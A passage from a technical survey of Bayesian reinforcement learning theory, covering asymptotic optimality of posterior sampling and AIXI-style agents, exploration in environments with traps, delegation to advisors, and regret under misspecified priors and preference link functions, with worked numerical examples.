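If each step has a utility between 0 and 1, $D$ can equal the horizon. $\kappa$ is then about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20. Wu and Sun's bounds are also polynomial in $\kappa$.

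Rescaling the utilities reduces $D$ only if the person's answers become correspondingly noisier. With $D = 1$, the person prefers the best trajectory to the worst 73 per cent of the time, and $\kappa$ is about 5. With $D = 10$, they do so 99.995 per cent of the time. The bound is therefore worse for a more reliable person, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the person's errors reflect the size of a utility difference.

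The bound probably exaggerates the problem, because it treats every comparison as the least informative one possible. Under the logistic link, the statistical information in an answer is proportional to the link's slope at the actual difference in utility. With $D = 10$, an answer about two nearly equal trajectories carries about 5,500 times as much information as one about the best and worst trajectories. A learner that has eliminated the bad policies mostly compares trajectories that are nearly equal.

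### Starting with offline data

A learner often has some data before it begins to act. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a posterior sampling method for bandits that computes a posterior from old comparisons made by a person of limited competence, then uses it as the prior for the online phase.

Agnihotri and colleagues do the same for a learner that knows neither the dynamics nor the utility. Their bound on simple regret depends on how likely the old comparisons alone are to identify a nearly optimal policy.

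The information argument used for Dueling Posterior Sampling indicates how large the benefit can be. In the two-arm example, if old comparisons have made the learner 99 per cent sure which arm is better, the entropy falls to 0.056, and the bound on the second choice's regret over 100 comparisons falls from 8.3 to 2.4.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from expert demonstrations. Every term in its regret bound grows like the square root of the number of online rounds and shrinks as the number of demonstrations increases. The analysis requires a lower bound $\gamma_{\min}$ on the probability that a demonstration visits each state-action pair the expert uses. If that probability is 0.01 for the rarest pair, 10,000 demonstrations provide only about 100 visits to it, and errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits are still about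 0.1.

Old data also matter less as the online run gets longer. Suppose a pair already has 10,000 recorded visits. Over the first 10,000 online visits, the sum of the errors $1/\sqrt n$ is about 83, compared with 200 for a learner that starts with no data. Over the first million, it is about 1,810 compared with 2,000, a reduction of less than 10 per cent.

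## Asymptotic optimality in general environments

The finite-time bounds so far assume a manageable set of states or a restricted class of models, and most also assume that the environment resets after each episode. Many problems meet neither condition, because the learner may never see the same situation twice and may be unable to undo its mistakes. Existing theory covers such problems, but most of its guarantees hold only in the limit.

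### Environments without states

A general environment assigns a probability distribution over the next observation and reward to every possible history and next action. The history is the sequence of all past actions, observations and rewards, so the next observation and reward can depend on something that happened a million steps ago. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that no finite Markov decision process can represent, in which the learner receives a reward of 1 whenever it correctly classifies the current step number as prime or composite.

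The learner starts with a countable class of environments, such as all computable ones, and a prior that gives each a positive probability. This prior covers both unknown dynamics and unknown utility, because each environment specifies how observations and rewards are generated. Unknown utility here means that the learner doesn't know the rule that generates rewards, though it sees every reward it receives. The theory does not cover hidden rewards or preferences.

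Let $x_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$, and let $\gamma_k$ be the weight that the learner gives to the reward at step $k$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$ is the weighted average of its future rewards:

$$V_M(\pi \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, x_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

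The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. If $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 44 steps.

A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap $V^*_M(x_{<t}) - V_M(\pi \mid x_{<t})$ tends to zero on the histories the policy produces. This gap is the per-step measure from the discussion of discounted value, so it excludes losses that earlier actions made unavoidable.

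### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to tend to zero with probability 1. Optimality in mean requires only the expected gap to tend to zero. Weak optimality requires the average gap over all steps so far to tend to zero with probability 1. Strong optimality implies the other two, neither of which implies the other.

A two-armed bandit shows how they differ. One arm always gives reward 1, the other always gives reward 0, and the learner discounts by a fixed factor $\gamma$. The table lists three schedules for playing the zero-reward arm.

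| When the learner plays the bad arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on | No | No | Yes |
| Twice in a row, starting at step t with probability 1/t | No | Yes | Yes |
| From step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, with probability 1/n for each n | No | Yes | No |

The first schedule, from *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, has only 20 mistakes in a million steps, so regret is logarithmic. But the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at each mistake, however late it occurs.

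In the second schedule, the chance of a mistake at any step tends to zero, but mistakes never stop. Repeating the bad choice matters because the value averages over the learner's future random choices, so a small chance of a mistake hardly lowers the value. But once the first bad choice is in the history, the second is certain, so the gap is again at least $1-\gamma$.

In the third schedule, the chance of being in a bad stretch also tends to zero. With probability 1, infinitely many bad stretches still occur, and at the end of each one the learner has spent at least half of its time steps so far on the bad arm.

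### How a Bayes-optimal learner stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal learner need not satisfy any of the three definitions. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a steady action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a new action that gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the new action always giving 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to the rewards of 1 starting at step $i$, for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ The discount factor is 0.9.

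Trying the new action once, at step 0, succeeds with probability 1/4 and is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. Cohen and colleagues show that a learner that fails at step 100 should not try again. By backward induction, the optimal plan is to try at step 1, at step 7 if that fails, at step 106 if that fails too, and then never again.

After the third failure, the learner assigns a probability of only 1/109 to the new action ever producing reward. Another trial can raise the learner's value by at most 0.5/109, about 0.005, but it loses about 0.05 if the action again produces no reward, which is almost certain. The steady action provides no evidence about the new one, so the learner never tries the new action again. A more patient learner runs more trials, but for any fixed discount factor below 1 it eventually stops.

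Suppose the new action starts to yield reward at step 1,000. From then on the learner loses 0.5 per step, or 499,500 over the first million steps, even though there is no trap and a single trial of the new action would end the loss. The prior probability that the reward starts after step 106 is 1/216, so Bayesian regret grows by at least 0.0023 per step forever.

The learner has made no error by its own standard, since the trial had a lower expected value under its beliefs than the alternative. A Bayes-optimal learner weighs the discounted value of information, whereas asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment, including ones the learner considers very unlikely.

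The standard Bayes-optimal learner for general environments is AIXI, an uncomputable agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Its prior covers all computable environments and favours simple ones. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) credit Orseau with proving that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in that class. They also show that the choice of prior can make AIXI perform far worse.

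For any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that favours one particular environment. This environment matches the learner's ordinary expectations while the learner follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The prior weights this environment and the ordinary expectations in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Both predict the same observations as long as the learner follows the policy, so the ratio stays fixed. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner assigns probability 0.99 to deviation leading to permanent zero reward, so deviating is worth at most 0.0099. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than 0.01. If the learner has a finite lifetime, then for any computable policy there is a prior that makes it the only optimal policy for that whole lifetime.

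A designer would not pick one of these artificial priors on purpose, but the result means that Bayes-optimality alone guarantees almost nothing about performance in the true environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, such as posterior sampling, to alleviate the problem.

### Posterior sampling without episodes

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* adapts posterior sampling by replacing the episode with the effective horizon. The learner follows each sampled policy for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps before sampling again, and the tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ decreases towards zero.

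In the example above, suppose the new action starts to yield reward at step 1,000 and the learner's last failed trial was at step 900. The chance that a later draw is an environment where the action already yields reward rises towards 1/903. With a draw every 44 steps, the learner discovers the change after roughly 40,000 steps. It loses about 20,000 in reward before then and nothing afterwards.

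The paper proves that this learner is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment with positive prior probability. The episodic proof relied on the true and drawn environments having the same distribution, which does not hold when the true environment is fixed. The new proof instead shows that the learner's predictions become accurate enough that any environment it is likely to draw yields a good policy.

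First, the posterior probability of the true environment $M^*$ does not tend to zero, because data from $M^*$ cannot keep providing evidence against it. All the posterior probabilities converge, so from some step on, a finite set of environments has all but $\delta$ of the posterior probability, and each environment in the set has probability at least $w_{\min} > 0$.

Second, a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that a Bayesian learner's predictions under its own policy converge to the truth. Nearly every environment that still has substantial weight must then give nearly the same predictions, as long as the learner keeps following that policy.

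But comparing policies requires predictions about actions that the learner might not take. The random draws help because, on each draw, the learner follows the best policy for any given environment in the finite set with probability at least $w_{\min}$. One effective horizon can span two draws, so the learner follows that policy throughout with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. Let $\hat M$ be the environment drawn. If the predictions of $M^*$ and $\hat M$ differed by $d$ under that policy, they would differ by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ under the learner's actual behaviour. So once the predictions differ by less than $2\beta w_{\min}^2$ under the actual behaviour, they differ by less than $2\beta$ under that policy. With a further $\beta$ allowed for rewards beyond the horizon, the policy's values in the two environments are within $3\beta$ of each other.

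Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy in $M^*$ and $\hat\pi$ for the best policy in $\hat M$. With the history left out of the notation,

$$V_{M^*}(\pi^*) \le V_{\hat M}(\pi^*) + 3\beta \le V_{\hat M}(\hat\pi) + 3\beta \le V_{M^*}(\hat\pi) + 6\beta .$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal in $\hat M$. The whole argument fails with probability at most $6\delta$. Since $\beta$ and $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the gap tends to zero in probability. It lies between 0 and 1, so its expectation tends to zero too.

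The proof gives no rate, because it does not bound how long the average disagreement takes to fall below the required threshold of $\delta\beta w_{\min}^2$. If $w_{\min} = 0.001$ and $\beta = \delta = 0.01$, the disagreement must fall below $10^{-10}$ for the proof to bring the gap below 0.06 with probability 0.94. The threshold also depends on the data, through $w_{\min}$.

Posterior sampling is not strongly optimal. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues) gives a counterexample in which a hidden path opens at some unknown step or never, and checking it takes a detour of several steps. If the path never opens, turning back is best after the first step of a detour, but the learner continues because it has committed to the plan it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing loses at least 0.045 in value, and this happens infinitely often. Sampling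 a new plan at every step might avoid this loss, but the learner may then never finish an experiment, and the paper notes that asymptotic optimality requires exploring for a full effective horizon infinitely often.

The 2016 paper left open whether any policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues identify one for geometric discounting, an agent called Inq, whose probability of exploring depends on how much information it expects to gain. Strong optimality requires randomness. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can guarantee a long-run gap below 1/4 in every computable environment.

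Kim and Lee prove a slightly weaker version of strong optimality for an agent that has no model of the environment. The agent predicts its future discounted reward after each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and acts at random with a small fixed probability. With probability 1, its gap eventually stays below a chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires the agent to act at random in at most 1 step in 1,000 and predict reward over 66 steps.

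The main assumption is that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its rewards. This is hard to satisfy because that distribution depends on the agent's policy, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a theoretical device called a reflective oracle. They also repair the optimality proof of an earlier agent, Self-AIXI, by replacing assumptions they consider unjustified with random exploration.

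### From a vanishing gap to sublinear regret

Regret also counts the losses that the gap leaves out. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* connects the two through a condition called recoverability. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal discounted policy in $M$. The environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[V^*_M(x_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V^*_M(x_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty .$$

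The subscripts show which policy produced the history. In words, a learner that behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy can expect nearly as much from then on as one that behaved optimally throughout.

The weights $\gamma_t$ must also be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than $t$. If some steps had zero weight, the learner could act badly in them without lowering its value. If the horizon grew in proportion to $t$, a single period of exploration could take up a fixed fraction of the learner's total time.

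Under these conditions, optimality in mean implies sublinear regret. Let $d_k$ be the difference in expected reward at step $k$ between any comparison policy and the learner. Recoverability makes the two policies' prospects nearly equal at late steps, and asymptotic optimality ensures that the learner comes close to realising them. From some step $t_0$ on, the discounted average of the future $d_k$ is therefore below $\varepsilon$. Because the weights never increase, we can write an ordinary sum as a combination of discounted sums with non-negative coefficients, which gives

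$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k \le (1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + (m+1)\,\varepsilon + c\,H_m(\varepsilon), \qquad c = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Dividing the bound by $m$ leaves at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a horizon of 44 and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, the bound after a million steps is about 20,000, or 0.02 per step. If $t_0$ is a million instead, the bound exceeds a million, which is the most the learner could lose. One cannot tell from the theorem which case applies.

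Recoverability is a strong condition under ordinary geometric discounting. Suppose undoing a mistake takes 10 steps without reward in a world that otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mistake loses 65 per cent of the remaining value, whether it happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000, so the environment is not recoverable, although a person would call the mistake easy to fix. The paper suggests weights such as $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which make the learner more patient over time. At step one million, its effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 9,200 steps, and the same mistake loses only about 0.5 per cent of the remaining value.

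The earlier example, in which a button gives a reward of 3 and ends all further reward, violates recoverability. Only a learner that has not pressed the button can still gain reward, so the difference in the condition never vanishes. The optimal discounted policy has linear regret in this example because it plans with discounting while the benchmark is undiscounted, and better learning cannot remove that regret.

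### What exploration costs when there are traps

Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality is a dangerous requirement, although it seems modest in a world with traps, where a trapped learner counts as optimal once it does as well as the trap allows. They consider learners that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and assume that the true environment offers no "heaven" (the learner's value does not approach the maximum of 1). They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognisable chances to cause it stop recurring. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

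The proof considers something the learner has tried only finitely many times, such as jumping off a cliff, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Some computable environment matches the true one until the next jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The learner's history fits both environments. If it never jumps again, it remains short of the optimal value in the second environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore keep jumping. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7 per cent.

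For weakly optimal learners, they prove a similar result about opportunities that occur in a positive fraction of steps. They describe posterior sampling as weakly optimal, although the 2016 paper proved only optimality in mean and left the weak version open. Posterior sampling is dangerous either way. The environment with heaven at the bottom of the cliff predicts everything the learner sees until it jumps, so its posterior probability does not tend to zero. The learner therefore continues to sample this environment occasionally, and the best policy there is to jump.

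A fixed rate of random action has the same effect. If Kim and Lee's agent has two actions and chooses at random in 1 step out of 1,000, it takes each action at least once every 2,000 steps on average. If one action is always fatal, the agent is unlikely to survive 10,000 steps.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable for a Bayes-optimal learner to stop exploring. The learner with the steady action lost 0.5 per step because it stopped exploring too soon, but the same caution would have saved its life if the new action had been jumping off a cliff. Whether a learner should keep exploring depends on how much it knows in advance. The cliff argument works because the learner must succeed in all computable environments, however far-fetched. A prior that gives no weight to environments with heaven at the bottom of a cliff removes the reason to jump, but someone has to supply the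 knowledge that justifies the prior.

Exploration can also cause high regret in environments without traps. In another example from the 2016 paper, one arm gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal learner stays with the first arm and has a regret of 10 over 1,000 steps. Posterior sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, which results in a regret of about 500. It has lower total regret than the Bayes-optimal learner only after about 50,000 steps.

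### Asking an advisor

No learner can reliably avoid an unknown trap on its own. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 forever, the other gives 0 forever, and the learner does not know which is which. Its first action reveals the answer, but if it chose wrong, it cannot recover. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the learner can delegate any action to an advisor, then observe the advisor's action and its outcome.

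The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take some optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. It may otherwise perform poorly. In a bandit, where no action destroys long-term value, an advisor that chooses at random meets both conditions.

Each of the learner's $N$ hypotheses specifies both the dynamics and how the advisor behaves. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, the learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If so, the learner takes the action, which is safe provided the true hypothesis is among those remaining. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The learner also permanently discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, because an implausible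 hypothesis could otherwise force it to keep delegating forever.

Delegation is informative because it happens when hypotheses disagree about the advisor. Under the drawn hypothesis, the advisor takes the intended action with probability above $\epsilon$, and under some other hypothesis it never does. If the advisor takes the action, the learner can rule out the other hypothesis, and if the advisor repeatedly declines, the drawn hypothesis becomes less likely.

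Averaged over a uniform prior, the normalised regret is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{u}{\eta}} + \frac{u}{\eta^2}\Big(A + \frac1\epsilon\Big), \qquad u = T(1-\gamma)\ln N,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how costly a non-fatal error can be. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. Longer intervals reduce the second term, because the learner changes policy less often, but they increase the third and fourth. The best balance makes all four proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Total regret then grows like the 3/4 power of the planning length $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the number of delegations only like the 1/4 power.

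This bound measures regret against the optimal policy from the first step, in environments that may contain traps. It holds at each sufficiently large $\gamma$, not just in the limit, though with an unspecified constant. The planning horizon it requires is still discouragingly long. For 10 hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 9$, with the constant set to one, the per-environment bound falls below the largest possible loss only when the learner plans over more than 276 million steps. The designer must also fix $\gamma$ in advance, and the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

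Kosoy's theorem assumes that the reward is a known function of the state. It can still apply to an unknown reward if the learner observes the reward and it takes finitely many values, since we can then include the latest reward in the state. The unknown rule for generating rewards becomes part of the dynamics. This does not work when the learner sees only preferences, because it never observes the reward.

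Cohen and colleagues extend the idea to all computable environments with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, but the guarantee has no convergence rate. The mentor need not be an expert, but the guarantee is correspondingly weaker than Kosoy's, because Mentee may never do better than its mentor.

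More recently, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how much help a learner needs when it may never see the same state twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they prove that in general a learner must either keep asking for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless.

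Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend that approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their learner asks for help when the current state is far from the relevant states in which it has already asked. They assume that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar states. Regret against the mentor and the number of questions then both grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

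If $n$ numbers describe each state, regret over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithms. Halving the average regret therefore takes about 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about four million times as many when $n = 10$.

The learner in this result never observes a reward. It learns about good behaviour only from the mentor's actions, so it can perform nearly as well as the mentor without learning the utility. If the mentor pursues the wrong goal, the learner will too, and its regret against the mentor will still be low.

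## When the prior or the preference model is wrong

Bayesian regret is an average over the learner's own prior, so it does not show what happens when that prior is wrong. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) point to the extreme case of a learner that is certain of one environment. Its Bayesian regret is zero because it always takes the action that is best under its prior. If it is mistaken, it can lose the same amount in every episode forever.

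A learner's beliefs can fail in three ways. Its prior may give the true environment too little weight, which usually slows learning. Its model may exclude the true environment, or it may compute its posterior only approximately, and either of these can make regret grow linearly.

### Too little weight on the truth

The sharpest results concern bandits. Below, $T$ is the number of rounds, $K$ is the number of arms, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of at most $14\sqrt{KT}$ under any prior, and that under some priors no learner can achieve regret below $\sqrt{KT}/20$.

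Regret can be much lower with an informative prior. If the learner knows the mean of the better of two arms and the gap $\Delta$ between them, but not which arm is which, its regret never exceeds $\Delta + 578/\Delta$, however long it plays. For a gap of 0.1, this limit is about 5,780. The constant is loose, since a learner that always played the worse arm would need about 57,800 rounds to accumulate that much regret.

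Liu and Li instead fix the true environment and study how regret depends on its prior probability $p$. With two actions and two candidate models, they show that the regret of posterior sampling is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T/p}\ \text{ in general,}\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is close to } 1.$$

The constants depend on how far one observation can shift the odds between the models. Matching lower bounds show that the dependence on $p$ and $T$ cannot be improved in the worst case. The first rate is about 70 times as large at $p = 0.0001$ as at $p = 1/2$.

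In the hard case for a poor prior, one action has mean reward 1/2 under both models, so trying it reveals nothing about which is true. The other has mean reward $1/2 + \Delta$ under the true model and $1/2 - \Delta$ under the false one. The learner tries the second action only when it samples the true model, which at first happens about once every $1/p$ rounds, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true model. It needs roughly $1/\Delta^2$ trials before its beliefs shift much, so it incurs regret of $\Delta$ per round for about $1/(p\Delta^2)$ rounds, or $1/(p\Delta)$ in total. Over $T$ rounds, regret is largest when $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{pT}$, which makes the total of order $\sqrt{T/p}$. With a million rounds and $p = 0.01$, this $\Delta$ is about 0.01 and the total regret is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

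The learner recovers eventually because evidence rarely counts against the truth for long. Let $p_t$ be the posterior probability of the true model, $\ell_*$ the probability density it gives to the next observation $x$, and $\ell_\eta$ the density under model $\eta$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{p_t}\sum_\eta p_t(\eta)\,\frac{\ell_\eta(x)}{\ell_*(x)}.$$

Each ratio averages to 1 over $x$, which has density $\ell_*$, so the expected value of $1/p_{t+1}$ is $1/p_t$, whatever action the learner chose. By a standard inequality for such processes, the posterior probability of the truth has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

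That reassurance concerns long runs. For short ones, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare posterior sampling under the correct prior $P$ with posterior sampling under a wrong prior $P'$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If the mean rewards of the arms never differ by more than $B$, the expected total rewards differ by at most

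$$2\,T^2\,\varepsilon B.$$

In any round, the distributions of the two learners' choices differ by at most the distance between their posteriors. That distance is at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, so over $T$ rounds the two runs diverge with probability at most $2T\varepsilon$. A run that diverges adds at most $BT$ to the regret.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $B = 1$, the bound allows a loss of 0.2 over 10 rounds. Over 500 rounds it allows a loss of 500, the most the learner could lose. The loss can actually grow with $T^2$. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which a learner using the wrong one loses about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, provided that arms far outnumber rounds and $T\varepsilon$ is small.

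The bound extends almost unchanged to partially observable Markov decision processes, a class that includes problems with unknown dynamics and unknown utility. The bound grows in proportion to the number of posterior samples used for each choice. A learner that draws two environments per comparison, as Dueling Posterior Sampling does, would therefore get a bound twice as large as with a single draw, if it sampled from exact posteriors.

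### What a better prior costs

One precaution is to spread the prior widely. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* gives a price for this when rewards are linear in $d$ unknown numbers with a normal prior. The 2026 paper bounds the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling by a sum of two terms which, up to constants and logarithms, are

$$d\,r\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}\quad\text{and}\quad \sigma d\sqrt T,$$

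where $r$ limits the length of an action vector, $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance and $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards. Only the first term depends much on the prior, and it does not grow with $T$ beyond logarithms. With $d = 10$ and $r = \sigma = 1$, a prior standard deviation of 1 in every direction makes the first term about 32, and a standard deviation of 10 makes it about 316. The second term is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. Excess caution is therefore a one-off expense. The bound still averages over the wide prior, so it does not prove that widening protects a learner in every environment.

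The learner can also estimate its prior from earlier tasks of the same kind. Simchowitz and colleagues show that for $K$ arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and independent Beta priors, $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ tasks, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the correct prior. With six arms and ten rounds per task, keeping the guaranteed loss below 1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, for which the formula gives about 1.4 million tasks. If the prior is normal and allows correlation between arms, $K^4$ replaces $K^2$. In a simulation with six correlated arms and ten rounds, however, 5,000 exploratory tasks were enough for the learner to perform nearly as well as one given the correct prior. A version that learned only the prior means levelled off at a much lower reward.

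Any remaining error in a learned prior may keep adding regret however long the agent runs. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) uses a learned sequence model in place of an explicit prior. Its bound on regret per period includes a penalty for an imperfect model, and this penalty does not shrink as $T$ grows. According to the paper, earlier work on the version without context found a penalty that depends on the square root of the model's excess loss and is unavoidable in general. If the penalty is proportional to that square root, halving the penalty requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

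Another remedy is to start with several candidate priors and use the data to choose among them. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) proves a Bayesian regret bound for this approach, but assumes that the true prior is drawn from the learner's distribution over candidates. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) covers selection among whole learning algorithms, and it too still requires a correct prior at the level where the selection is made.

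A wrong prior can look much less harmful in simulations. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested normal, t, exponential and beta priors and found sublinear regret with all four, though regret varied more early on under heavy-tailed or asymmetric priors. Such tests provide little evidence about regret under a prior that gives the truth almost no probability.

### A model that excludes the truth

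If the true environment has prior probability zero, no amount of data can raise it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that under suitable conditions the posterior then concentrates near the models in the prior's support that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true density $g$ and a model density $f$, this is

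$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\ln\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\right],$$

the average evidence per observation in favour of the truth over the model. If one wrong model has a divergence of 0.02 and another 0.03, a thousand observations favour the first by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

When the model is wrong, the posterior may never settle on a single answer. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that it ends up confined to a set that may contain several points, and may never converge within that set. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin but allows only for a 40 or a 60 per cent chance of heads. Both models fit equally well, and the log odds between them move up or down by 0.405 at each toss. After 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner is almost certain of one of the two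 wrong values. It will later become just as certain of the other, and will keep switching between them.

In these examples, the data do not depend on what the learner believes. When a learner acts, its actions affect the data it collects, so the best-fitting model can depend on those actions. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies how posterior sampling behaves when it has two models of a two-armed bandit and both are wrong. When the models recommend different arms, the outcome depends on which model better predicts each arm's rewards. The table shows the outcomes for arms with true means of 0.6 and 0.5 and normal noise of variance 1.

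| Model A, which prefers arm 1 | Model B, which prefers arm 2 | Long-run behaviour | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.5 | Each arm supports the model that recommends it, so the learner settles on one arm by chance | 0 or 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | Each arm counts against the model that recommends it, so the learner alternates forever | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.55 | Model B fits both arms better, so the learner settles on arm 2 | 0.1 |

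Regret can be linear in all three rows. In the first, a run of bad luck can make the learner abandon arm 1, after which it collects no data that could correct the mistake. In the second, the learner never becomes certain, and by symmetry it plays each arm half the time. In the third, the model that fits both arms better ranks them incorrectly. Dai and colleagues list zero regret when one model fits both arms better because, in the case they tabulate, that model also ranks the best arm first. Model A ranks the arms correctly but is much further from the truth, so its posterior probability goes to zero. Bayesian updating weights models by how well they predict the data, not by the decisions they lead to.

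A wrong model can also be harmless. Bubeck and Liu's two-armed method assumes normal rewards with variance 1, but its bound of $\Delta + 578/\Delta$ holds for any rewards whose tails are no heavier than that distribution's. The learner has the wrong noise distribution but the right means, and only the means matter for choosing an arm.

### A wrong link function

With preference feedback, the likelihood includes a link function, which encodes an assumption about how people make mistakes. A learner with the right dynamics and a prior that includes the right utilities can still fail if this function is wrong.

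Suppose Z is worth 0, X is worth 0.3 and Y is worth 1, and people choose by a linear link with slope 0.4. They prefer Y to X with probability $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.78$, and X to Z with probability $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. A learner compares these two pairs until it knows both rates, but it assumes a logistic link. Its estimate for X, on the scale where Z is 0 and Y is 1, is

$$\hat x = \frac{\ln(0.62/0.38)}{\ln(0.62/0.38) + \ln(0.78/0.22)} = \frac{0.490}{0.490 + 1.266} \approx 0.28.$$

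The learner must now choose in each episode between X for certain and a lottery that gives Y with probability 0.29 and Z otherwise. The lottery is worth 0.29, which is less than X's true value of 0.30 but more than the learner's estimate of 0.28. The learner therefore takes the lottery and loses 0.01 per episode on average, forever. Further comparisons of the same two pairs only make it more certain of its wrong estimate.

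The loss from the wrong link hardly matters for a long time. If ordinary learning adds regret of $\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, the wrong link's loss of $0.01N$ is smaller until episode 10,000. After a million episodes, the wrong link accounts for 10,000 units of regret and learning for only 1,000.

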